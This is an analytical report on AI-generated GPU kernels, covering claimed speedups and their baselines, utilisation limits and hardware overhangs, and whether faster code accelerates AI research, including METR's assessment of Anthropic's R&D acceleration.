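Databricks, a data and AI company, reports some of the largest kernel speedups over code already used for serving. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (Li, Khudia and Jin) describes a system that writes a separate kernel for each array size. On NVIDIA's B200 GPU, its kernels for parts of the model Qwen 3.5 122B ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best versions in vLLM, a widely used open-source server for language models.

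Databricks gives no throughput figure for the whole server. The effect depends on how much of the server's time the old kernels took:

| Old kernel's share of running time | Time saved at 1.8x | Time saved at 5.2x | Time saved by an instant kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2% | 4.0% | 5% |
| 20% | 8.9% | 16.2% | 20% |
| 50% | 22.2% | 40.4% | 50% |

The savings would also be smaller if a new kernel worked for only some requests. The post's detailed example is a kernel for Gated DeltaNet. The best version was 1.6 times as fast as the original, which is below the range Databricks advertises, so the larger speedups must come from other kernels. It reached that speedup only for one layout, with four sequences in a batch, and Li and colleagues call it safe for that layout but not a universal replacement.

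Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did test its kernel in a complete server. Its agents wrote an attention kernel for Llama 3.1 8B that was 84% faster than the human-optimised one in FlashInfer. In SGLang, another open-source server, the new kernel cut the wait for the first token by only 3%. Amdahl's law implies that attention originally took about 6.5% of that wait, if the kernel was as fast in the server as in the test. Attention takes a larger share when prompts are long, so the same kernel could save more on long documents.

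Other changes to a single step have had effects of similar size. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* describes a change to SGLang that merged two steps of a mixture-of-experts model into one kernel launch. The developers reported that this increased throughput by 4.6% with 16 requests running at once.

Replacing the whole server can bring larger gains where existing software is weak. SyFI (2026), a team at the University of Washington, built VibeServe, a system of agents that writes a complete server for a given model, chip and type of traffic. In a common, heavily optimised setup, its server only matched vLLM and SGLang. In other cases, it was 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast. These speedups came from the whole server, including how it schedules and batches requests, so they don't measure the gain from kernels alone.

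### Together's 3.7x and a moving baseline

The largest recent claim for a commercial serving system is Together AI's. Cross (2026), in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*, reports that Together Compiler, launched on November 4, produces up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X. At that rate, a company could serve the same traffic with 27% of the GPUs. The figure comes from Together's own benchmarks, and nobody has published an independent check. Cross doesn't name the baseline or say how much of the gain comes from kernels rather than other changes, such as splitting the model differently across GPUs.

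Other work on the same chip shows how such a gain can divide up. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) reports throughput at several stages of tuning the language model MiniMax-M3. These figures aren't specific to AI-written code. The four-GPU runs handled 128 requests at once:

| Number format | GPUs sharing the model | Stage | Output tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 4 | First version | 297.8 |
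| 8-bit | 4 | Tuned | 623.7 |
| 4-bit | 4 | First version | 212.1 |
| 4-bit | 4 | Tuned | 716.8 |
| 4-bit | 2 | Tuned further | 943.5 |

The 4-bit version became 4.45 times as fast overall. Tuning with the four-GPU layout fixed made it 3.38 times as fast, and the later two-GPU result was 1.32 times as fast as that. Because these factors multiply, comparing their logarithms is a fair way to split the gain, and it puts about 82% before the layout change and 18% after. The 82% is an upper limit on the share from better kernels, since tuning within a fixed layout can also improve other parts of the server.

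The speedup also depends on the starting point. The first 4-bit version was slower than the first 8-bit one, although 4-bit numbers take half as much memory traffic. A sensible operator who could accept either format would have started with the 8-bit version, and the final result is only 3.17 times as fast as that. The speedup from tuning the 8-bit version fell from 3.14 times with 32 simultaneous requests to 2.09 times with 128.

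On AMD's newest chips, the baseline can change a lot within a month. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* records a 7.7-fold rise in throughput on vLLM between March 1 and March 26. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* records a 110.5-fold rise in 26 days. The first SGLang version produced only 20.4 tokens per second per GPU, and developers made 31 improvements, including storing the weights in 4 bits.

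A 3.7-fold gain would therefore be remarkable over well-tuned code, but over a model's first working version it could be less than ordinary updates deliver in a few weeks. According to Cross, Together says it can raise throughput within 24 hours of a new open model's release, so early, poorly tuned versions are a natural comparison for its product. A gain over those versions would still save compute, but only until the public code caught up.

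Together AI's 28% gain has a clearer baseline, the company's own hand-written megakernels. Together AI measured an increase from 1,649 to 2,118 tokens per second with Llama 3.2 1B on a B200. The gain is far below 3.7x, as one would expect against code that specialists had already worked on for months. It also covers only a very small model on one type of chip.

### What outsiders cannot see

No laboratory publishes a full account of the compute it has saved with AI-written code. That account would need to include how many chips run each new piece of code, how long the code stays in use, and how much compute the agents spent finding it, including failed searches. Meta says KernelEvolve optimises code that serves trillions of requests a day, and the research paper reports hundreds of trillions of inferences a day for Meta's ad ranking. These figures are too vague to calculate what share of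 Meta's computing benefits.

Open-source projects provide more information about the code but less about its use. Two servers, SGLang and LMDeploy, have accepted AI-written kernels from *Kernel-Smith*, a system trained to improve kernels by evolutionary search. Anyone can read and time those kernels, but nobody knows how many GPUs run them. Measurements on complete servers may become more common with tools like the agent described in AMD's *GEAK v4*, which can look for bottlenecks in a live SGLang or vLLM server and test each change there.

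The published figures could be higher or lower than what companies have actually saved. Companies have little reason to announce a search that found nothing, but they also have reason to keep their best methods secret. A laboratory that had cut its training costs by a fifth might not want its competitors to know.

The amount of compute saved depends on what would have happened without AI, which even a complete list of speedups wouldn't show. If Google's engineers would have found the same tiling rule three months later, AlphaEvolve saved 1% of three months of Gemini training, plus the engineers' time. But they might never have looked for it, because the kernel took only about a twentieth of the run and they had more urgent work. In that case, the saving lasts for as long as Google uses the kernel.

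## Could the gains create a hardware overhang?

A hardware overhang is a stock of installed chips that could support much more capable AI once better software is available. Faster low-level code could unlock some of that capability. Utilisation figures leave room for at most a two- to fourfold gain in typical large training runs, about as much as a few months of ordinary growth in computing power and algorithms. The gain would matter more if that growth had stopped, or if one developer suddenly got the whole gain.

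### What the term means

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described a "computing overhang" in their 2012 essay *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. In their scenario, hardware keeps getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write. By the time somebody writes it, there is enough cheap computing power to run very many copies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "hardware overhang" in much the same sense in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* adds that as soon as one powerful AI system existed, there would probably be many.

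Bostrom was asking how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of his chapter, summarises the argument with a formula:

growth in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because a system can become more powerful by running on more chips. One reply in the same discussion is that hardware overhangs have probably been used up already and are one-off events.

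People also use the term for a situation that could arise before AI reaches human level. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum discussion of the term's competing meanings, suggests calling this a "pre-AGI" overhang, where AGI means artificial general intelligence. It exists if someone could invent an algorithm good enough for AGI before training runs reach the largest attainable size.

Some people argue that a pause in AI development would build up this second kind of overhang. If a law stopped large training runs while companies kept buying chips, the largest run their hardware could support would keep growing, even though nobody could legally start it. When the pause ended, developers could make several years' worth of progress at once.

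Better kernels could add to either kind, by letting existing chips run more copies of a model or complete a larger training run. The argument that they would cause a sudden jump has four steps:

1. Installed chips do much less useful work than they could.
2. AI systems can remove most of this inefficiency quickly.
3. The improvement reaches the whole stock of chips at once, as a software update.
4. AI capability therefore jumps.

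### How much faster could training run?

The evidence for the first step is good. If a run has utilisation u, perfect code in the same number format could make it at most 1/u times as fast. At 40% utilisation, that limit is 2.5 times in theory and about twice in practice, because chips don't reach their advertised peak speed.

Many runs have utilisation well below 40%. Pedersen and colleagues measured 608 training jobs that one NVIDIA research group ran on H100s in 2025 and found an average utilisation of 25%.

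| Training | Utilisation | Limit at the advertised peak | Limit at 80% of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, up to 16,000 H100s | 41% | 2.4x | 2.0x |
| NVIDIA jobs on 1,024 H100s | 35% | 2.9x | 2.3x |
| All 608 NVIDIA jobs | 25% | 4.0x | 3.2x |
| Beam, 6,144 B300s | 21% | 4.8x | 3.8x |
| NVIDIA jobs on 5,888 H100s | 14% | 7.4x | 5.9x |

Even the last column is optimistic for large runs, because chips lose time when they work together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that communication overhead is about 10–15% on 64 GPUs, and that splitting a model into four consecutive stages leaves GPUs idle for about 15–25% of the time. If engineers could avoid neither loss, the ceiling would fall to roughly 51–65% of peak, and a run at 40% of peak could become only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast.

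Mixture-of-experts models are especially hard to run efficiently. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. According to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), matrix products take about 70% of the running time in a conventional model, Llama 3 405B, but under 50% in DeepSeek-V3. Without optimisation, sending tokens between chips can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time.

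In the same report, NVIDIA's software trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1,233 TFLOP/s per GPU on GB300 systems. The company Reflection trained Beam on the same type of system at about 470 TFLOP/s per GPU. The comparison isn't like for like, because the models differ and NVIDIA's software supports 8-bit and 4-bit training, while Beam mostly used BF16. But the 2.6-fold difference suggests that developers could get part of the available speedup from published methods.

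Better kernels can't recover all the time a training run loses. Beam's run needed 103 recoveries in 22 days. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, only 77% of that time went into steps that counted towards the final model, partly because the cluster spent 1.7 days on other work. Multiplying that share by the average utilisation of 18% shows that the run used about 14% of its chips' theoretical capacity. Fixes to how the system detected failures and saved progress raised the productive share of the time to 92% for the last fifth of the steps.

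Low utilisation can also result from a better model design. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares four training configurations on 64 GPUs, calculating hardware use as the model's FLOP divided by utilisation. One configuration learned most per FLOP, but another learned most per unit of hardware over the longer part of the run. A developer might therefore accept lower utilisation for a design that needs much less arithmetic. Raising utilisation by switching to a different design could cancel out some algorithmic progress.

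### Where there is more room

For serving, 1/u is a poor guide to the possible speedup, because memory-bound work has low utilisation even when its kernels are good. Recommendation models are an extreme case. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured 1.43% utilisation while training one, so 1/u would imply a possible speedup of 70-fold. But these models usually do little arithmetic relative to the amount of data they look up in large tables, so even perfect arithmetic kernels would speed them up far less than that.

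The larger opportunity in serving is to avoid repeated work and wasted memory traffic. An AI agent's requests mostly repeat text that the server has already processed. SemiAnalysis explains that the server therefore has to send each conversation to the chips that hold its stored context, or move that context efficiently between chips and slower memory. Coding agents that can change a whole server can improve more here than those that write one kernel. The ceiling on utilisation does not limit the savings from skipping work.

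Chips with immature software also have plenty of room for improvement. Throughput on one AMD chip, for example, rose more than sevenfold within a month. However, these chips make up a small part of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, with data to January 2026, attributes over 60% of that power to NVIDIA chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. If poorly supported chips provided a tenth of the total and better software made them four times as fast, the total would rise by 30%.

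Smaller number formats raise the hardware's maximum speed. On NVIDIA's GB200, Pedersen and colleagues found that large matrix products ran about 1.8 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and about 3.4 times as fast in a 4-bit format. Whole training runs speed up less. If matrix products take half of a run's time, making them 3.4 times as fast shortens the run by about 35%.

In one training run, lower-precision arithmetic gave almost no speedup. NVIDIA researchers were training a model on 6,144 GPUs with a mix of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. When they switched to BF16 alone, as they did several times while debugging, the number of operations per second stayed roughly constant. Something other than peak arithmetic speed was evidently limiting the run, so better software might still achieve much of the speedup that the smaller formats offer.

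### Can AI find the gains quickly?

Some waste is easy to remove once noticed. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model that was trained on 256 H100s with a detailed debugging setting left on. Turning it off raised utilisation 2.5-fold. In their review of NVIDIA's clusters, only about 20% of workloads reported utilisation, so similar faults could easily have gone unnoticed. An AI agent that checked every job could plausibly find many of them within days.

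A kernel can also slow training beyond its own running time by delaying other kernels. During Beam's training, a routine normalisation kernel occupied so many of the GPU's multiprocessors that the communication kernels had to wait. Replacing it with a version from another NVIDIA library cut the time per training step by 10%. An agent might find such conflicts if it could profile the whole run, but would probably miss them if it timed kernels one at a time.

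The gains could also come suddenly. An AI-written kernel saves compute only if it is faster than the existing one. Claude models recently reached that threshold, on average, in the JustGoal tests on four operations. If models reach it for many kernels at about the same time, steady improvement in the models could produce an abrupt saving in compute.

Gains of this kind have historically been slow, though. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. He had AI models estimate the FLOP used by each record-setting entry and compared these estimates with training times. From 2024 to 2026, improvements other than reductions in FLOP contributed only about a 1.1-fold speedup.

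The contest began with well-optimised code, so Gundlach also made a rough estimate for earlier years. Training GPT-2 XL cost about $43,000–50,000 in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. Hardware had become about 10 times cheaper per FLOP, and the new run needed about a third as many FLOP. Those two changes alone would have cut the cost to roughly $1,400–1,700. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of about 2.25 to better utilisation and similar gains. He warns that his data could be off by a factor of four, so the true gain may have been negligible.

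These figures may understate the value of low-level work. Gundlach argues that much of it makes larger models possible instead of directly reducing cost. An eight-GPU contest also has few of the network problems and failures that waste time on thousands of chips. Still, people optimising a fixed training task saved far more by improving the algorithms than by improving their execution.

### Would a software update reach every chip?

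Installing a faster kernel takes little time. For Beam, a typical restart took about an hour, including the time to return to full speed. Yet Reflection held many of its infrastructure fixes until a planned relaunch near the end of training. Developers have reason to be cautious during a run, since a change that introduced an error could waste weeks of work.

No single update would speed up all the world's chips. A kernel tuned for one chip, array size and number format may be slow or useless elsewhere, and many companies own the hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories. A laboratory that kept a discovery secret would speed up only its own share of compute, while publishing the code would spread the gain further but also help its competitors.

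### How many months of growth is a doubling worth?

A one-off gain can be expressed as the time that ordinary growth would take to produce the same increase:

months = 12 × log(gain) / log(growth per year)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Installed computing power grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, but its growth should slow towards 2.5-fold if the current sales trend continues. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for serving agents most recently grew 4.6-fold a year, because newer chips improved in memory and communication as well as arithmetic.

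Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Epoch AI calls this "software progress" because better training data may account for much of it.

| What grows | Growth per year | Months to match a 2x gain | Months to match a 4x gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5x | 5 | 10 |
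| Installed AI computing power | 3.3x | 7 | 14 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | 9 | 18 |
| Capacity for serving agents | 4.6x | 5 | 11 |
| Algorithmic progress, best guess | 10x | 4 | 7 |

Training compute and algorithmic progress multiply, so on Epoch AI's central figures their combined effect would grow fiftyfold a year. At that rate, a twofold efficiency gain equals about two months of growth, and a fourfold gain about four. Across the 80% interval, a twofold gain equals between one and a half and four months. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving equals about two days of growth in training compute alone.

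The estimate of algorithmic progress is the weakest part of this calculation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds about a threefold gain a year, and Gundlach finds 1.6-fold for small models with fixed training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the rate might be 60-fold, measured by the fall in compute needed to match an existing level of capability. If the true rate is 1.6-fold and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a doubling of efficiency equals about four months of progress.

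Developers also have to turn the extra compute into capability. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. If growth in training compute and better algorithms, together equivalent to fiftyfold more compute a year, explained all of that rise, doubling the compute would add about 2.5 points. That would be noticeable, but far from the sudden change Bostrom had in mind. It would also require the developer to use all the extra compute for a larger training run.

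Bostrom's original concern depends more on the number of copies that could run, so serving costs are the better comparison. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by five to ten times a year for frontier models. Doubling serving speed is equivalent to about four to five months of that decline. It would also immediately double the number of copies that could run, but only for models and chips that the new code supports.

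A doubling could still be very valuable to the company that gets it. The largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Doubling the speed of every workload at the largest centre would be like immediately adding a second one of the same size. But total computing capacity is already growing as other sites are built, and after the doubling it would continue to grow at its usual rate from a higher level.

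### Gradual gains, secret gains and pauses

In normal conditions, companies would probably absorb most of the gain as it arrived, because they install faster kernels one at a time and have plenty of uses for the chip time they save. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, describes demand for AI chips as still outstripping supply, so few chips are sitting idle until better software arrives. Hardware has also improved in large steps. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

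A late, sudden gain for one developer is more worrying. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which the economist Robin Hanson describes a scenario where a small team with tiny resources finds a big software innovation and rapidly pulls ahead. Hanson doubts this would happen. Low-level code is an especially unlikely route for a tiny team, because a four- or even tenfold gain would still leave the team far behind companies with thousands of times as many chips.

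An efficiency gain could make more difference between leading companies. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, so doubling efficiency is worth six to eight months of spending growth. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the best openly available models 6–7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. A secret gain could noticeably lengthen or close a gap of that size. It would also be worth relatively more if chip growth slowed. If installed capacity grew only 1.5-fold a year, a doubling would be worth about 20 months of growth instead of 7.

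A pause on large training runs could bunch these gains together, because developers would keep finding improvements but couldn't use them in those runs until the pause ended. The example below assumes that the pause lasts two years and that better code eventually doubles training speed. It also assumes that installed capacity grows 2.5-fold a year if chip purchases continue, and that algorithms improve threefold a year if research continues.

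| What continues during the pause | Gain from chips | Gain from algorithms | Gain from code | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases, research and code tuning | 6.25x | 9x | 2x | 112.5x |
| Research and code tuning | 1x | 9x | 2x | 18x |
| Code tuning only | 1x | 1x | 2x | 2x |

On a logarithmic scale, faster code accounts for about 15% of the combined gain in the first case, 24% in the second and all of it in the third. Capping chip purchases therefore increases the share that comes from faster code, but makes the jump at the end of the pause much smaller.

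The first row may overstate the overhang from a real pause. Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, although they would still need chips to serve models. Algorithmic progress might also slow. Epoch AI argues that much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. Nobody could test such innovations in large runs during the pause.

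Companies would still have a strong commercial reason to make models cheaper to serve, and some of the resulting code could also speed up training. A cap on chip purchases would strengthen that incentive, because better software would be one of the few remaining ways to get more computing done. This work would be difficult to stop because it is part of running existing products.

If a pause capped chips but allowed research, better algorithms would be a larger problem than faster kernels. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of hardware. The argument mainly concerns better algorithms, which have no ceiling comparable to a chip's peak speed. Regulators could limit the jump in capabilities from either source by raising the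 permitted size of training runs in stages when the pause ended, although a limit in FLOP would not count the gain from algorithms.

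## Do faster kernels speed up the research that produces them?

Faster kernels probably speed up AI research by letting the same chips run more experiments, but the published savings are too small to make much difference. In a simple model of research, doubling experiment throughput makes software progress about 37% faster, while a 1% saving like Gemini's adds less than half a percent. If AI sped up its own research only by writing faster code, the gains would also shrink as chips approached their maximum speed. However, AI systems now help with far more of the research than kernels, and in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's published figures don't show how much of this came from low-level code.

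### How the loop works

When an AI system writes faster code, a company's chips get through more work each day. Researchers use the extra chip time to test more ideas for designing and training models, and some of those ideas lead to a model that is better at writing fast code. This is a narrow case of AI helping to build its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. The company says it has not yet reached that point.

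There is some direct evidence that better models help people write faster code. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of about 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, but the task closely resembled the work that the loop depends on.

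Faster code doesn't always lead to more experiments. Agents often tune a kernel for one array size on one chip, while researchers keep changing the models they test, so a kernel that speeds up a production run may be useless in an experiment with a different design. But a new design may have no good kernel, and an AI system that writes a decent one in hours could let researchers test ideas that would otherwise run too slowly. Laboratories don't publish enough for outsiders to tell which effect is larger.

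AI-written kernels save engineers' time as well as chip time. Meta's KernelEvolve, for example, takes hours to do work that takes an expert weeks. The engineers can then do other research, even if the new kernel is no faster than the one they would have written.

### What doubling throughput is worth

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a simple model of these two inputs in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

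pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of its starting value. Labour measures how much faster researchers work. Research compute is the computing available for experiments, excluding final training runs and serving. Software progress here means algorithmic progress.

If faster code doubles the throughput of experiments and nothing else changes, software progress becomes 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. A 1% saving in time raises throughput by a factor of 1/0.99, and 1.0101^0.45 is only 1.0045. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for compute, with labour taking the rest:

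| Change in experiment throughput | Faster software progress, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.45 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% less time per experiment | 0.3% | 0.45% | 0.7% |
| 1.2x | 6% | 9% | 14% |
| 2x | 23% | 37% | 62% |
| 4x | 52% | 87% | 164% |

The effect on overall AI progress is smaller. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of that progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so doubling experiment throughput would make overall progress about 24% faster (2/3 × 1.37 + 1/3 = 1.24). The same kernels might also speed up the final training run, but only as a one-time gain equal to a few months of ordinary growth.

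The model assumes that labour and compute can partly replace each other. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, compares inputs that can't replace each other to left and right shoes. If research worked that way, extra throughput would be very valuable to a company with more ideas than chips but almost worthless to one short of ideas. Greenblatt thinks his formula is reasonable for changes of less than about thirtyfold. It describes the pace of research at one moment and doesn't account for the fact that good ideas tend to become harder to find.

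### When would the loop keep growing?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses an equation that includes this tendency:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of the algorithms, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and E is the compute spent on experiments. A larger β means the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster, and a larger λ means extra compute helps more. The equation leaves out research labour, on the assumption that compute is the main bottleneck.

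Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If faster kernels double E once, the growth rate immediately rises by a factor of 2^λ. This faster growth in A makes new ideas harder to find, which gradually brings the growth rate back to its old path. The algorithms remain better than they would have been without the faster kernels, but they no longer improve faster.

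The loop would keep growing only if better algorithms kept producing faster code. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and each 1% improvement in A raises throughput by φ%. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λφ − β), so it increases only if λφ exceeds β. If λ and β are equal, this requires throughput to grow faster than the algorithms improve.

Chips can't sustain that for long. *The Price of Progress* estimates algorithmic progress at threefold per year, and at that rate throughput would have to more than triple every year. A run at 40% utilisation can at most roughly double its speed in the same number format, so it would reach that limit in under eight months. After that, φ would be close to zero and progress would slow again.

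The wider loop, in which AI also proposes ideas and runs experiments, has no such ceiling on its labour term, but it is much less clear whether this loop would keep accelerating. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, some experts expect several years of progress within one year, while others expect harder problems or limited compute to prevent this.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

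The most detailed outside evidence on the wider loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal figures for benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models.

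METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

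The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

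METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis could have shown whether a shortage of chips was slowing research, and therefore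 how much research would gain from faster kernels.

METR's public figures don't isolate low-level code. According to Bot Mutiny, they also don't divide the acceleration among the stages of model training. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more. This suggests that AI sped up research by saving time on writing experiments, whether or not they ran any faster.

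Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much kernels could have contributed. If AI-written code had raised Anthropic's experiment throughput by 20%, overall progress would have been about 6% faster, which is about 8% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Even a twofold rise in throughput would account for only about 31% of a doubling, and Anthropic has not reported a gain of that size.

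### Did AI or extra research compute cause the acceleration?

Karthik Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that METR's 80% figure overstates AI's contribution, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute as well. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the compute used for experiments could still have grown faster.

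Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive. In Greenblatt's model, which Tadepalli also uses, this alone makes software progress 1.46 times as fast. The researchers can now prepare twice as many experiments, so the company doubles research compute too, which multiplies the pace by another 1.37. Together the two changes double the pace. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gain comes from labour and 45% from compute.

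Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, and leaves 20% for other causes. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives these figures and quotes a researcher at Anthropic who felt "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

Tadepalli acknowledges weak points in the argument, including its assumption that each additional unit of compute costs Anthropic the same amount. This is probably false, because Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers. If the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of research compute, Anthropic would add less of it, and AI would account for 80% of the joint effect of AI and added compute instead of 55%.

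Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips into research, but AI's share of the joint effect would reach 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a whole year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe. A much larger exponent for labour would also support METR's case, but he considers the necessary ratio implausible. He thinks companies' spending on staff and research compute suggests an exponent below 0.55.

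The disagreement may be partly about how to divide credit between AI and extra research compute. The extra compute became more useful because AI gave researchers more experiments to run, so METR may have credited AI with the effect of both. Tadepalli himself suggests this explanation. The distinction still matters for policy, because if extra compute produced much of the gain, a cap on research compute would slow the loop more than METR's 80% implies.

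If Tadepalli is right, faster kernels also matter more, because better code is a cheap way to get more experiments out of existing chips when additional ones are expensive. A kernel written by AI doesn't fit neatly into either side of his split, because AI causes the gain but does so by increasing research compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track how laboratories allocate compute. Such figures would help test Tadepalli's claim, although a count of chips alone would miss any gain from faster code.

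### Staff productivity and Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a fourfold productivity gain, based on a staff survey. Anthropic still judged that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace at which its models improve, because the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. It estimated that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

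Greenblatt thinks doubling overall progress takes a far smaller productivity gain, if productivity means that employees do everything faster. Software progress would have to become 2.5 times as fast if training compute keeps growing at its usual rate. With research compute unchanged, this takes a labour gain of 2.5^(1/0.55), about 5.3-fold. A true fourfold gain would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast. But his best guess at the time, published by Redwood Research, was only about 1.55-fold, so he doubted both the survey figure and Anthropic's conversion.

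The amount of code staff write is also a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa converts this to a 2.83-fold gain in research productivity by assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding. In Greenblatt's model, that gain makes software progress 1.77 times as fast. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5-fold, partly because AI may write longer code for the same job or code that hardly anyone needs.

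By October, informal polls of Anthropic's staff, taken through emoji reactions on Slack, put the gain at about twelvefold. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. If the twelvefold gain were real, Greenblatt's model would imply nearly threefold overall progress, well above METR's central estimate. Staff may be overestimating how much AI helps them, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at a similar figure of about tenfold. Cotra gives labour and compute equal weight and allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Under these assumptions, AI's help has to keep growing just to sustain the doubled pace, unless compute also grows faster.

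Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, to meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, where it called a speedup of more than twofold plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

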